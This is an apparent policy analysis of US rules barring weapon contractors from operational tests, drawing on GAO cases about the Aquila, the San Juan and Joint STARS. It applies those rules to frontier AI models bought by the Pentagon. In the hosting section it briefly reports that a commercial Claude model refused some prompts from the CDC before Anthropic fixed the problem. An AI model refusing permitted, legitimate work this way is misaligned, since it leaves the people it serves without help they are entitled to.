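At the time, the Pentagon objected mainly that testers needed the contractor's knowledge. In September 1987 the Under Secretary of Defense for Acquisition wrote to GAO that the people analyzing the Aquila data often needed the company's help to understand a technical problem. The Under Secretary added that the contractor had no vote in the scoring conferences, so it "cannot be deemed to exercise undue influence".

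The second part of this defense is weak. GAO had watched the panel accept the contractor's claims with little debate and without checking them, so the contractor did not need a vote to influence the score. The first part is stronger, since the company probably did know more than anyone else about why a parachute might open early. GAO answered that in the tests of the M1 tank and the Humvee, contractors had only given technical advice about the equipment. Their expertise was therefore available, but they could not argue about the score. The Army's 1988 policy abandoned that compromise in the scoring conferences. The new rule was safer, but the panel needed another way to find out when an explanation was technically wrong.

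Another objection was cost. The Pentagon agreed with GAO that the lack of normal maintenance support had limited the F/A-18 test, but said it could not afford to have a complete maintenance organization in place just for testing. It added that F/A-18 squadrons were exceeding its readiness goals. That is a fair point about how the aircraft turned out, but it does not show how the squadrons would have done alone, because they were still getting a good deal of help from contractors.

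Excluding contractors could also cause delay. To keep the contractor's mechanics out of the Aquila test, the Army would have had to wait for test equipment, manuals and trained soldiers, or test the aircraft without its full maintenance. GAO accepted that there were good reasons to field weapons quickly, but replied that skipping a proper test could cost more. The Army had spent over a billion dollars on the Sergeant York, an anti-aircraft gun, before the program was canceled. Conahan argued in 1989 that neither the Sergeant York nor the Aquila, which had also been canceled by then, should have got as far as it did. These examples support testing early and honestly, but they do not show how long a particular test should wait so that soldiers can replace the contractor's mechanics.

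The Pentagon also argued that, in a test without expert help, users' failings could be mistaken for the system's. It told GAO that the Aquila's problems arose largely because the troops didn't know how to use it. This was partly true. Test officials thought the operators would have found more targets if they had searched more methodically, and the Army planned a further test with better training. GAO replied that the most serious problems, with launching the aircraft, detecting targets and surviving enemy fire, came more from the system than from the soldiers. Most of the maintenance problems required better diagnostic equipment and procedures, and the built-in diagnostic equipment correctly detected and located faults only about 38 percent of the time.

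It was also unclear how many of the errors were the soldiers' fault. The scoring panel blamed Army personnel for 24 of the 89 failures that would have ended a mission. A separate analysis for the Army's test agency found that in seven such cases the hardware, software, quality control or diagnostic procedures might also have contributed. The Army's Human Engineering Laboratory drafted a report criticizing the ground control station, where the workload could exceed what operators could handle and some of the controls they needed were hard to reach.

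If soldiers fail because they lack the training they would have in a war, the test is unrealistic, and the Army should train them and try again. If they have had that training and still fail, the difficulty of using the system is one of the things the test was meant to discover, and an engineer who steps in to help would hide it.

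## What counts as taking part: two disputed tests

Congress did not define what it means to be "involved in the conduct of" an operational test. Two tests from the 1990s, of a submarine's combat system and of a radar aircraft, help clarify the phrase. Nobody could establish whether the contractor's staff were still aboard the submarine while its test was running. In the aircraft test, everyone agreed that contractor staff were aboard but disagreed about whether their presence mattered.

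### IBM aboard the San Juan

The AN/BSY-1 is a combat system, built by IBM for the Navy's attack submarines, that processes sonar signals and launches weapons. The Navy's Operational Test and Evaluation Force tested it aboard the U.S.S. San Juan from November 1, 1990, to May 17, 1991, and recommended it for the fleet. A House subcommittee chairman then asked GAO whether the test had been independent of IBM and the Navy's program office, and GAO responded in *Navy Acquisition* (1992).

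The Navy barred anyone the testers did not need from the submarine during testing. It could authorize a visit if the submarine needed support or the test director asked for technical help, but the visitors had to leave before testing resumed. Officials on both sides told GAO that all contact between the testers and the program office had ended in October 1990, when the Navy certified the system as ready. But according to the submarine's records, staff from the program office and IBM had been aboard on days set aside for the test.

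One of those days was February 1, 1991, when IBM employees came aboard with staff from the program office and the Naval Undersea Warfare Center to launch a Tomahawk cruise missile, not to make repairs. The Navy had postponed the Tomahawk launches after certifying the combat system, so the program office had to show again that the missile was ready. The February 1 launch did that. It was preparation for the operational test rather than part of it, but the operational test resumed later the same day.

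On May 11, six days before the test ended, staff from the same three organizations visited to make repairs. They replaced a towed array, a line of sonar sensors that the submarine pulls behind it, and repaired the computer that processed its sonar signals. Both had malfunctioned earlier in the test, and the crew had been unable to fix them. The Navy let the visitors start work because the test director had written formal reports on the problems. Testing again resumed the same day.

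The Navy could not produce a record in either case showing that the visitors had left first. The testers told GAO that people had transferred between the readiness launch and the operational launch of the Tomahawk. They also argued that only authorized participants could have been aboard during testing, because their reports would have noted any exceptions. That argument is weak because it relies on the testers' records being complete, and GAO had found that they were not. The test director was supposed to keep a running journal, partly so that the Navy could answer later questions about the test. Only handwritten observations by the director and others survived, without a full chronology or a list of who took part. The director had since left the Navy, and later directors had no firsthand knowledge of the test.

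The Pentagon's Director of Operational Test and Evaluation could not fill the gap either. The Director's staff assistant and a supporting contractor made four visits during a test of more than 250 events, and no testing was under way during two of them.

GAO therefore reached no conclusion on whether the test had been independent, but it thought the visits created the appearance of a conflict of interest. It did not accuse IBM's staff of operating the system or altering data.

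The departure times matter because the Navy's rule made repairs acceptable by separating them from the test. A technician who boards during a pause, replaces a part and leaves cannot help with the next event. If the technician is still standing behind the sonar operators when testing resumes, the operators may ask for advice, or the technician may spot a fault first.

GAO compared the visits with the Navy's rule, but the statutory bar on contractors also applied to major programs at the time. The February launch raises no problem under the statute if the visitors left in time, because the launch was not part of the operational test. The repairs in May are harder to defend. Repairing a system during a test counts as taking part, as the combat-role exception implies, and the statute does not mention pauses. The Navy would have to argue that nobody is "conducting" a test while it is suspended.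 That seems reasonable if the testers actually suspend the test and don't later treat the repair as the crew's work.

### Why it matters who made the repair

The Navy's testers used repair times to judge how well the crew could keep the equipment working. The average for 12 failed parts was 176 minutes, 85 percent over the requirement, which was therefore about 95 minutes. This average understates the repair time because the submarine carried no spares for two of the parts. The crew never repaired those two, and the testers counted only the time spent detecting and locating their faults.

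Finding the cause took about 78 percent of the total repair time, according to GAO. The built-in fault detection did not work well, and the troubleshooting instructions were too long to be much use in an emergency. On average, then, the crew spent about 137 minutes on diagnosis and 39 minutes on everything else, such as fetching and fitting the part and checking the result.

IBM's engineers would probably have been quickest at diagnosis, the stage where the crew was slowest. If they had handled all 12 failures and found each fault in 40 percent of the time the crew took, the average would have dropped to about 94 minutes, just inside the requirement, even though the fault detection and the instructions were no better. The Navy might then not have seen the need for the software change it later installed, at an estimated cost of $2.1 million, partly to improve error detection and reduce false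 alarms.

GAO did not say whether the May 11 faults were among the 12. If the testers left them out, the average covered only the faults the crew could deal with, plus the two that had no spares. If the testers included them and used the contractor's repair times, the average partly measured IBM's repair work. The fairest treatment is to record each such fault as a failure the crew could not repair and to report the contractor's work separately.

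The Navy judged the system suitable despite poor reliability and slow repairs, because it had been available more than 96 percent of the time. Availability can also depend on outside help. A submarine on wartime patrol could hardly stop to pick up engineers, so a computer that the crew could not repair might stay broken until the submarine returned to port.

### Eighty contractors in Bosnia

Joint STARS is an airborne radar system that tracks vehicles on the ground. The Air Force installed it in refurbished Boeing 707s, and the Army operated its ground stations. The $11 billion program was due to start its initial operational test in November 1995. Instead, the Pentagon sent two aircraft and 13 ground stations to Europe to support the military operation in Bosnia, and the testers evaluated them there from January to March 1996. They combined the results with those of a joint developmental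 and operational test held the previous summer.

In September 1996, GAO's *Joint STARS Production Decision* warned that the system "may not have been tested in a realistic, unbiased manner". In April 1997, GAO's *Tactical Intelligence* gave several reasons why the system was not ready for full production, including the amount of contractor help, poor test results, old airframes and immature software.

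The test plan allowed contractor staff to maintain the aircraft on the ground but not to help in flight. The Army's maintenance plan for the ground stations used no contractors at any level. In practice, about 80 contractor employees deployed to support the aircraft. Three or four systems engineers flew on every mission to keep the system stable and troubleshoot it, while three or four software engineers worked full time on the ground developing fixes. Each ground station had a contractor representative on site, and five more served as a repair depot at Rhein-Main Air Base in Germany.

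The Air Force's testers wrote in their final report that the test director had agreed to more contractor participation than section 2399 (now section 4171) permitted. Testers rarely admit in writing to breaking the contractor bar. The admission also bears on what "involved" means. The engineers were there mainly to support the system and fix what went wrong, so the testers evidently thought that people could be involved in a test without running it or recording its results.

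The combat-role exception could have covered only part of this work. It might have allowed contractor staff to maintain the aircraft on the ground, to the extent that the military planned to use them for this in combat. But GAO described their help in Bosnia as going well beyond what the military planned for combat.

The military took the contractor's engineers to Bosnia when it needed the system, which is some evidence of its real plan, and arguably better evidence than any document. But the Pentagon told GAO that it had needed extra contractor staff because the aircraft were still in development, which suggests a temporary arrangement. Even after the deployment, the Under Secretary of Defense for Acquisition and Technology was telling the Air Force to examine how far it should rely on contractors for support in the field. The question was still open, so the Secretary could hardly have had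 a firm plan to send engineers on every combat mission.

### The Pentagon's defense

In its reply to GAO, the Pentagon did not directly acknowledge exceeding the legal limit. It said that contractors would have stayed within section 2399 if the deployment had been "solely" an initial operational test, and that they were in Bosnia to support the mission. It added that the deployment had worked the system harder than an ordinary test would have.

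This was a good reason to send the engineers, because a commander in a real operation should not lose a working radar so that testers can collect cleaner data. But it is a much weaker reason to substitute the results for the test Congress required. The Pentagon could have treated Bosnia as useful experience and held a proper test afterward. In GAO's view, low-rate production could have continued in the meantime.

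The help also made some of the results hard to interpret. The Pentagon told GAO that crews had resolved most software faults in the air in less than ten minutes. But the contractor had to help with 69 software problems during the 41 missions, so those times may reflect how quickly its engineers worked. The engineers were on every flight, which left the testers no missions without them for comparison. The Air Force's testers complained that the contractor's involvement had made it harder to tell whether Air Force technicians could repair the system.

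The Director took a similar view. According to the magazine Flight International, the Director reported that it was "very unlikely" that Joint STARS would have met its availability requirement without significant contractor support. The Director also warned in the report that this support might "mask certain deficiencies".

The Bosnia data still had some value. Contractor help normally makes a system look better, so a failure despite that help is good evidence against the system, while a pass is much weaker evidence in its favor. Joint STARS failed its mission reliability requirement with the engineers aboard, and it would probably have done no better without them. It passed on availability, so that was the doubtful result.

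The Air Force's testers and the Director still disagreed about the overall result. GAO's *Test and Evaluation* (1997) reports that the Air Force rated Joint STARS "suitable with deficiencies", while the Director found it unsuitable "as tested". The Director also found that it had clearly met only 18 of 71 performance criteria, and would call it effective only for operations other than war. The law did not require the Director's report to be favorable, and the Pentagon approved full production five days after the report went to Congress on September 20, 1996.

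The Pentagon pointed out that fewer contractor staff had gone on Joint STARS's second deployment to Bosnia. GAO was not convinced, because officials had told it that contractor employees were still flying at the start of that deployment, and it understood that others in the United States might have been supporting the aircraft by satellite link. Counting the engineers at the airfield would miss those working remotely, and the same problem arises when an AI vendor repairs its model remotely.

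### What contractors may do at the test site

The Navy's Operational Test and Evaluation Force (OPTEVFOR), which tested the San Juan, now publishes fairly detailed rules for observers. Its *Test Execution Handbook* (2023) lets a program's managers and contractors watch an operational test, in reasonable numbers and with the approval of the force's head. Observers may not influence the test. They must take any concern to the test director and leave the crew and the test team alone. They may not reveal test data or results without the test director's permission, and their employer may not issue its own report before the Navy does.

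These Navy rules are looser than the Army's 1988 policy, which banned contractors from scoring conferences even as observers. The two policies can be reconciled because the Navy's observers watch sailors do their jobs, not officials deciding what counts as a failure. But the Navy also lets observers give input to support its analysis. Testers need to limit that input to technical explanations, or contractors could argue about the scores, as they did over the Aquila.

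Under OPTEVFOR's *Operational Test and Evaluation Manual* (2021), fleet personnel both operate and maintain the system in conditions as realistic as possible. Maintenance by contractors can still be realistic if contractors also maintain the system in service. GAO reports that in tests of the Tomahawk's weapon control system, the Director helped ensure that the testers used only ships' crews, while contract staff maintained the equipment as they did in actual operations. The combat-role exception exists for such arrangements. The engineers who flew over Bosnia, by contrast, were doing work that the plan had ruled out.

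Contractors may also supply data and the tools for reading them. The Navy's testers will use data from any source if the data qualify. But the contractor's staff should not handle the results of an operational test. When the Air Force tested an improved radar for its AWACS surveillance aircraft, it needed the contractor's equipment to extract the data. The Director insisted that the Air Force train its own people to run that equipment, which took the contractor out of the data processing. In another case, a contractor reported that a radar jammer's unreliable built-in test equipment had improved, and the Director questioned how the contractor had collected and interpreted the data.

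Some tests need outsiders to collect data or provide expert knowledge. The Navy calls them adjunct testers, and they work for the test director, who can remove them if they try to influence the test. Employees of the system contractor could not lawfully collect data in this role during an initial operational test, because the combat-role exception does not cover that work.

Some officials thought the limits on contractors went too far. In 1993 a Pentagon advisory panel on acquisition law complained that the Director was restricting contractors' part in operational tests even where the services considered it necessary. The next year the Pentagon proposed legislation to reduce the Director's authority. GAO opposed it, calling the problems "perceived rather than documented", and the proposals failed. The panel did have a point about cases like the San Juan's broken computer, where a complete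 ban on contractor repairs could end an expensive test early. The Navy's rule avoids this by letting contractors make the repair while the test is suspended, but it works only if someone keeps track of the contractors.

The Navy's handbook now tells test directors to write a running account during the test, in enough detail for others to reconstruct what happened, when, and who was involved. They may not rely on automatic recording alone, because recorders sometimes fail and analysts need a written account to interpret the electronic data. For contractor visits, a useful entry would give each person's name and employer, when they arrived and left, who asked for them, and what they changed. It would take a few minutes to write, and on the San Juan it could have settled the question GAO could not answer.

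### Working criteria

The statute does not state the following criteria, but testers could use them to decide whether a contractor's employee has taken part in a test and what to do if so.

- An employee who operates the system, advises its operators or repairs it while the test is running has taken part, even if military personnel are at the controls. It makes no difference whether the help comes from the next seat or over a satellite link.
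- Watching is not taking part, provided that the observer stays away from the crew and raises concerns only with the test director.
- A repair stays outside the test if the test director authorizes it, suspends the test, and confirms that the contractor's staff have left or disconnected before testing resumes. The original failure still counts against the system, and the contractor's repair time stays out of the crew's average.
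- Contractor staff with a planned combat role may do that job during the test, but only as much of it as they would do in war.
- The contractor may provide data, equipment for extracting them and technical explanations. Its employees should not process the test's results or help decide what counts as a failure.
- If the testers cannot establish where a contractor's employee was or what that person did, they should treat the results from that period as results obtained with the contractor's help.

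## Which AI purchases the rule covers

The contractor bar applies to few purchases of frontier AI. It can apply to a model that is part of a large weapon program, but almost certainly not to a chatbot for office staff or a research agreement with an AI company. Platforms that use a model to plan operations or find targets are harder to classify, though the bar probably doesn't apply to most of them. The Pentagon's own policy covers many more purchases, but the department can rewrite it or make exceptions.

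### Which programs count as major

Apart from missile defense, section 4171(a) requires an initial operational test only of a major defense acquisition program that buys a weapon system, or of a large part of one. Congress changed the definition of a major program in December 2025. Under the U.S. Code's *§4201 Major Defense Acquisition Programs*, a program now counts as major if the Secretary of Defense designates it as one, or estimates that it will eventually need more than $1 billion for research, development, test and evaluation or more than $4.5 billion for procurement, both in 2024 dollars.

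The old limits, in 1990 dollars, were $300 million for research and $1.8 billion for procurement. Congress multiplied the first by 3.3 and the second by 2.5. Some of the increase makes up for inflation, but an adjustment for inflation alone would have raised both limits by the same factor. The law firm Holland & Knight (2025) expected fewer programs to face the strictest requirements as a result. The Secretary can also adjust the amounts under section 4202.

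The type of spending matters as well as the amount. The Pentagon budgets for research and procurement separately from operations and maintenance, which covers many subscriptions and other services. If the Army pays for a hosted model out of its operations budget, that spending probably counts toward neither limit, however large it is.

Congress also exempted some kinds of program from the cost test and excluded others from the definition. The cost limits do not apply to a program that buys an "automated information system", whether as a product or a service, so such a program is major only if the Secretary designates it. Programs on the rapid prototyping and rapid fielding pathways are never major programs under section 4201, and since December 2025 neither are programs on the software acquisition pathway. The Secretary apparently cannot designate these excluded programs as major, because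 Congress made the whole definition subject to the exclusions.

A pathway is a set of rules for managing a purchase, and Pentagon officials choose which one a program follows. They cannot waive the contractor bar, but their choice of pathway can have nearly the same effect. If the program office puts the planning tool on the software pathway instead of the one for major weapons, the tool is no longer part of a major program and the bar does not apply. Congress may not have had contractors in mind when it added the exclusion that allows this.

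This exclusion is separate from the alternative testing route in section 218 of the fiscal 2026 defense act. Even if Congress narrows that route, as the Senate bill proposes, the contractor bar still won't apply to programs on the software pathway unless Congress also changes section 4201.

### Weapon systems and production lines

A major program falls under section 4171(a) only if it buys "a weapon system that is a major system". McCarter & English's *FY2026 NDAA*, another law firm's summary of the December 2025 changes, puts the new limits for a major system at $275 million for research or $1.3 billion in total procurement. A program expensive enough to be a major program will normally exceed these lower limits too, so they matter mainly for smaller programs that the Secretary has designated as major.

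Section 4171 does not define "weapon system." Congress used the wider phrase "weapons, equipment, or munitions" in section 139, so it probably did not mean section 4171 to cover every piece of military equipment. A program that writes memos is not a weapon system on any ordinary reading of the term.

A weapon system does not have to fire anything. The Air Force's testers treated Joint STARS, a radar aircraft, as subject to the contractor bar, although it only tracked vehicles for others to attack. They did so under the definition that Congress replaced in 2011, which was, if anything, narrower than today's. A software platform that finds targets and passes them to an artillery unit does a similar job.

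Production is also hard to define for software, because a company that hosts a model does not make a small batch of it and then a large one. One could argue that a program with no production line can never go "beyond" low-rate production, so subsection (a) never requires a test of it. One could also treat releasing the software to the whole force as the equivalent of full production. The first reading fits the text better, but it would let a program avoid the test just because its product is easy to copy. This problem does not arise for a model inside a missile or an aircraft, because the hardware has a production line.

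### A chatbot for staff

The department opened GenAI.mil, its portal for generative AI, in December 2025 with Google's Gemini. The portal had almost 1.7 million users by July 2026, according to Kelley (2026) in *GenAI.mil records almost 1.7M users, plans new model additions*. On August 31, the department added OpenAI's ChatGPT and xAI's Grok, as Vincent (2026) reported in *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon's enterprise genAI portal*.

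The contractor bar does not cover the purchase of GenAI.mil. The system looks like an automated information system bought as a service, so its cost alone cannot make it a major program. Even if the Secretary designated it a major program, it would not be a weapon system. The number of users does not matter under the statute, although a fault in the service could affect more people than a fault in most weapons.

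Some of those users may be officers who draft orders with the service during a war. That makes the service more important to test, but it probably does not make a general office tool a weapon system, just as planning an attack in a spreadsheet does not make the spreadsheet one.

The department tested ChatGPT before adding it. Tucker (2026) reports in *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today* that the department approved it for unclassified work after months of security testing. Security testers look for ways an attacker could steal data or get into the network. A product can pass their tests and still give a supply officer bad advice, which is the kind of failure an operational test should reveal.

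### A platform that uses a model

Palantir's Maven Smart System combines imagery and other intelligence so military staff can find targets and decide what to do about them. In May 2025 the Pentagon raised the ceiling on Palantir's main Maven contract from $480 million to nearly $1.3 billion, for work through 2029.

That ceiling is above the $1 billion limit for research but far below the $4.5 billion limit for procurement, so whether the rule applies depends largely on what the money buys. Licenses for finished software are not research. The ceiling is also only the most the government may order under one contract, while Section 4201 uses the Secretary's estimate of what the whole program will cost. That estimate could be lower than the ceiling, or higher if the program has other contracts.

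A contract worth more than the limits is not necessarily covered by the rule. Under an August 2025 agreement with Palantir, the Army can buy up to $10 billion of the company's software and services over ten years. That maximum is above both limits, but the agreement combines purchases for many users, and a shared contract is not the same as an acquisition program.

Even if Maven's costs were high enough, the department could argue that it is an automated information system, to which the cost limits do not apply. The department has traditionally excluded computers that are integral to a weapon from that category, so the more closely Maven is tied to the weapons that attack its targets, the weaker this argument is. But if the department manages Maven on the software pathway, it does not need the argument, because the program cannot be major.

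A platform like this is therefore probably outside the contractor bar unless the department runs it as a major weapon program. The planning tool in the Army exercise, which is likely to be much smaller than Maven, is probably outside it too. When the tool's model stops responding on the fourth day, section 4171(d) probably does not prevent the company's engineers from restarting it. The reasons to keep them out have to come from policy, the contract or good testing practice.

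### A model inside a weapon

The contractor bar is most likely to matter when a frontier model is part of a new aircraft, ship or vehicle. Bell is developing the MV-75, a tiltrotor aircraft, for the Army. Suppose Bell built a frontier model into the software that helps the crew plan a flight. The aircraft is a major program with a production line, so the Army must complete an initial operational test before full production. Bell's employees must stay out of that test except for work the Secretary plans for them to do in combat.

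The model would be part of the system being tested even though it would not be considered a weapon by itself. Department policy also makes it hard to leave the model out of the test, because the 2024 instruction requires an initial operational test to cover the system's capabilities from end to end, with all the related systems needed to use and support them. This would include a model that ran on the ground and sent its answers to the aircraft.

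The Army could buy the flight-planning software through a separate program on the software pathway. That would not be a major program, so the bar would not apply to a test of the software by itself. But if the Army used the software in the aircraft's initial operational test, Bell's staff still could not take part in that test. The software company's staff might be able to, because their employer may not be "the contractor for the system being tested".

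The bar usually doesn't cover an AI model added to an older weapon. The Pentagon approved full-rate production of the F-35 fighter in March 2024. If its maker, Lockheed Martin, now added a frontier model, the Air Force might well hold another operational test, but that would not be the initial test required by subsection (a). Coverage therefore depends on whether the aircraft is already in full production, not on how large a role AI plays in it.

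### A prototype agreement

In June 2025 the Pentagon gave OpenAI a prototype agreement worth up to $200 million, with an estimated completion date of July 2026. Prototype agreements pay companies to develop and try out something new, and they are exempt from many of the usual contracting rules. In July 2025 the Pentagon announced awards of up to $200 million each to Anthropic, Google and xAI. By the end of August 2026, three of the four companies had products on GenAI.mil, though the awards may not have paid for them.

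Each of these awards is far too small to be a major program. Even a single research program that used all four companies' full ceilings would have cost $800 million, which is $200 million below the threshold. A prototype agreement also does not have to be part of a program headed for production.

The company's engineers can therefore take part in trials under the agreement, and usually should, because the purpose is to find out what can be built. The danger is that officials will later use those trials as evidence that soldiers can use the product without the engineers' help. The law on prototype agreements often lets the department award a production contract after a successful prototype without holding a new competition. If it does, it must decide what kind of program it is starting, and the contractor bar may apply from then on.

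### How much further policy goes

The Department of Defense set its own limit on contractors in paragraph 3.3.c of its 2024 instruction. Employees of "the contractor for the system being developed" may participate in operational testing only to the extent that they are due to operate, maintain and support the system "when deployed in real DoD missions and operations". The paragraph resembles section 4171(d) but differs from it in important ways.

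The policy has no cost threshold and does not require the system to be a weapon. It applies to operational testing in general, not just the initial test, including assessments before production, follow-on tests of a changed system, and demonstrations on the rapid prototyping and fielding pathways. If the Air Force tested a new AI model in the F-35, the policy would limit Lockheed Martin's role, although the statute would not.

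The policy's exception is wider than the statute's, because "real DoD missions and operations" include much more than combat. Suppose a company supports a supply tool during disaster relief and everyday operations but will withdraw its staff if war breaks out. Under the policy, its technicians can do their usual work in a test, but section 4171(d) bars them from doing it in any initial operational test the section covers, because they have no planned role in combat. Both rules apply to such a test, so the technicians have to satisfy the stricter one.

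For a hosted model, the policy may therefore exclude fewer people than it first seems to. The vendor's staff run the service every day for real users, so they can probably do the same work during a test. But the vendor is not allowed to do anything extra, such as assigning its best engineers to watch one division's requests.

Paragraph 3.3.c also lacks the statute's reference to the Secretary's plans. A program office's support plan may therefore be enough.

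A vendor would have a weak argument if it claimed that its commercial model is not a "system being developed" because it was finished before the military bought it. The department issued the instruction for systems it acquires, and initial operational tests are supposed to use systems that are ready for production or fielding. So if the limit stopped when development ended, it would not apply to the tests where it matters most.

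The policy is stronger for programs on the Director's oversight list, because the Director has to approve their test plans. For other programs, the military service has to enforce the limit on its own. The criteria for the list include whether Congress or the department has a high level of interest in the program and whether the system provides or enables a critical warfighting capability, so a program does not have to be expensive to get on it. A targeting platform could easily qualify on those grounds.

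### Tests of software and services

Programs on the software pathway must deliver a usable product within a year of committing their funds, and new capabilities at least once a year after that. The department's instruction requires them to complete an initial operational test and does not let them replace it with an operational assessment, which is less demanding and may use an unfinished system.

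Elsewhere in the same instruction, however, the department lets an operational test agency choose between an assessment and an initial test for a software release. The choice depends on how critical the new capability is to the mission, and the Director must approve it for programs on the oversight list. One way to reconcile the two passages is to allow an assessment for an early release but require an initial test before full deployment. The contractor limit in paragraph 3.3.c applies in both cases, so a program office cannot avoid it by choosing the easier of the two.

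Section 218's exemption for new software programs may not cover tests that only the department's own policy requires. GenAI.mil and Maven do not automatically qualify as new programs, because both began before the act became law. If a service chooses to hold an operational test of an exempt program, the contractor limit in the department's policy still applies.

The department has separate rules for buying services, which may suit a hosted chatbot better. It requires operational testing of a service only if the purchase will affect troops' effectiveness in their missions. Using ChatGPT to shorten a memo would not normally meet that condition, but relying on it to plan a brigade's movement probably would.

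Even then, the test might show very little about the quality of the model's advice, which is what commanders most need to know. The department wants test strategies for services to focus mainly on whether the service can survive a cyberattack and work with other systems, so testers who followed that guidance could learn mostly about the network connection.

### What the department can waive

The department can make an exception to paragraph 3.3.c because it wrote the paragraph. The instruction has no special waiver procedure for this limit, but the Director, who approved the instruction, could presumably approve an exception, and the Secretary could order one. None of them can waive section 4171(d).

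Suppose only the vendor's engineers can restart a model after a crash, and the department has no plans for them to support it in real operations. In a follow-on test, the Director could let them restart it as an exception to policy and have the testers record the help. In an initial operational test to which the contractor bar applies, the program would have to arrange for the engineers to support the model in combat, teach soldiers to restart it, or continue the test without the model after a crash.

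The policy could soon become looser. GAO reports that in November 2025 the Secretary ordered the department to reduce test oversight and streamline its testing requirements. The Defense Acquisition University's *Policies and Guides Change Log*, which has entries up to April 2026, lists no change to the instruction since the department issued it in December 2024. With the department's revision of its test policies due by the end of 2026, a program office should check the current text in the Department of War's *DoW Issuances*, the official list of instructions and their latest changes. (The department now also uses the name Department of War.)

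### No test manual for generative AI

The instruction limits who may take part in a test of a frontier model, but the Department of Defense has not provided matching procedures for running one. The manual on operational testing of AI that it issued with the instruction "does not apply to reinforcement learning, generative AI, and other advanced types of AI". The department promised to update the manual when test procedures for these types of AI had matured.

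A frontier language model falls under both named exclusions because it generates text and its developer normally trains it partly with reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for good answers. The manual concentrates on supervised learning, in which a model learns from examples that people have labeled, such as photographs marked "tank" or "truck".

A platform like Maven can contain both kinds of AI. Testers could follow the manual for the part that recognizes vehicles in images, but not for a language model that turns the results into a list of recommended targets. Yet the staff officer uses both parts together, and an error in one may cause an error in the other.

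The instruction directs testers of AI systems to "DoDM 5000.97", which appears to be a mistake, because the AI manual is number 5000.101.

Despite the exclusion, frontier models are still subject to operational testing and the limit on contractors, because both come from the instruction. Testers can also borrow the manual's methods, including its terms on access to models, but they cannot cite the manual as a requirement if a vendor refuses. In December 2024 the department could reasonably say that it did not yet know how to test these systems. That position is harder to defend now that it has given chatbots to more than a million people.

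The Defense Acquisition University's log does not list the AI manual, so the log doesn't show whether the manual has changed. Even a revised manual might not change the limits on contractors, since the main limit is in the instruction.

### Which company is the contractor

In November 2024, Palantir, Anthropic and Amazon Web Services announced that they would offer Anthropic's Claude models to U.S. defense and intelligence agencies inside Palantir's platform, running on Amazon's cloud. Palantir was the integrator, the company that assembles the product customers use. If a planning tool built this way sent convoys over a destroyed bridge, the engineer who could fix it might work for any of the three companies.

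If the military contracts only with the integrator, the contractor bar probably covers only the integrator's employees under the narrow reading of "the contractor for the system being tested".

A direct contract with the developer can change this. If the department bought a model from OpenAI for an integrator to use in an aircraft's mission computer, both companies could count as contractors for the system. OpenAI's 2025 prototype agreement would not be enough by itself, because a contract to do research for the department is not a contract for every product that later uses OpenAI's models.

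If the cloud company resells access to another company's model, it may hold the contract instead of the developer. On the narrow reading, the bar would then cover the reseller's employees, who may be able to restart the service but not retrain the model. The distinction matters little when one company both develops the model and runs the cloud service, as Google can with Gemini.

A test under the department's instruction must include the people who defend the system against cyberattacks, where relevant, and the department lists cloud service providers among its examples. Including the cloud company's staff makes the test more realistic if they would defend the system in real operations, but it does not entitle them to adjust the model's answers. If the contractor bar applies to the test, any of them who work for the system contractor must also have a planned role in combat.

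The model's developer can reasonably be treated as a contractor under the policy, even when it only supplies the integrator. For an initial operational test, the department counts training, the help desk and future upgrades as part of the software. A developer that keeps sending new versions of the model is therefore still contributing to the system, unlike a company that sold the integrator a batch of screws.

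The department does not need to wait for a court to settle this. Testers can list in the test plan every company whose staff could change the system's answers, and set the same limits for all of them. The department could also require this in its contracts. It already issues purchasing guidance specifically for AI. *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements* (Harper, 2026) describes an October 2026 memo to acquisition leaders on carrying out President Trump's directives on "truth-seeking" and "ideological neutrality".

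The limits also have to appear in the integrator's agreements with its suppliers. The model's developer may never have signed anything with the Army, and a test plan binds only companies that have agreed to follow it.

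## Hosting and updating a model during the test

A company that hosts an AI model has staff who restart servers, adjust filters and install new versions around the clock. When the Army tests a planning tool that depends on the model, some of this work will happen during the test, and the testers have to decide how much of it the combat-role exception allows. Where the statute doesn't apply, the Pentagon's own limit on contractors has a similar exception and raises much the same question.

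### How frontier models reach military users

A model can run in the vendor's own cloud, in a classified commercial cloud or on isolated government hardware. The vendor's staff can do different things in each.

When a model runs in the vendor's own cloud, the vendor's engineers can restart it, rewrite its standing instructions or replace it without touching government equipment. The vendor may also run safeguards that affect the answers. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), a ruling in a dispute between the AI developer Anthropic and the Pentagon, safeguards on the commercial version of Anthropic's Claude can detect activity that the company considers harmful as it happens, and can sometimes intervene. In 2025 a commercial version of Claude refused some prompts from the U.S. Centers for Disease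 Control and Prevention, and Anthropic worked with the government and other companies to fix the problem.

In a classified commercial cloud, a cloud company runs the model in data centers set aside for secret government work. Since March 2025 the Pentagon has used Claude Gov, a version of Claude for national security users, through the platforms of Anthropic's partners. According to the same ruling, nobody disputes that Anthropic has no access to the model once it runs in a national security system. A safeguard scores the risk of users' prompts, but Anthropic cannot see the scores and the safeguard cannot block anything. If the model stops responding, the people who can restart it presumably work for the cloud company or the integrator, not for Anthropic.

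Isolated government hardware, for instance aboard a ship or in a command post, has no outside connection, so someone has to bring in updates as files and install them.

The usual division of work looks roughly like this, though a contract can change any of it:

| Task | Vendor's own cloud | Classified commercial cloud | Isolated government hardware |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restart the model | Vendor | Cloud company or integrator | Technicians on site |
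| Patch the software around it | Vendor | Cloud company or integrator | Technicians on site, with files from the vendor |
| Change a separate safety filter | Vendor | Whoever runs the platform | Technicians on site, if the vendor's license allows it |
| Replace the model | Vendor, when it chooses | Developer supplies the new version and the cloud company installs it | Developer supplies the new version and technicians install it |

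The table covers only filters that run as separate programs and check requests and answers. Developers also train models to refuse certain requests, and changing a setting does not undo that training.

The same model may be available in more than one of these ways. *Artificial Intelligence and a Reconfiguration of Military Power* (Annett and Giordano, 2026) describes plans to put commercial models such as xAI's Grok on both classified and unclassified networks. A division might use the vendor's cloud at its home base and a copy of the model on isolated machines in the field. The Army should test the arrangement it plans to use in war, because an engineer who can restart the cloud model in seconds may be unable to reach the copy in the field.

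### The case for including the vendor's staff

If the vendor will host the model in war, its staff should take part in the test. Running the servers is part of operating the system, one of the jobs Congress listed in the exception. A data center engineer is in much the same position as a company mechanic who goes to war with an aircraft, because the division will depend on the engineer's work.

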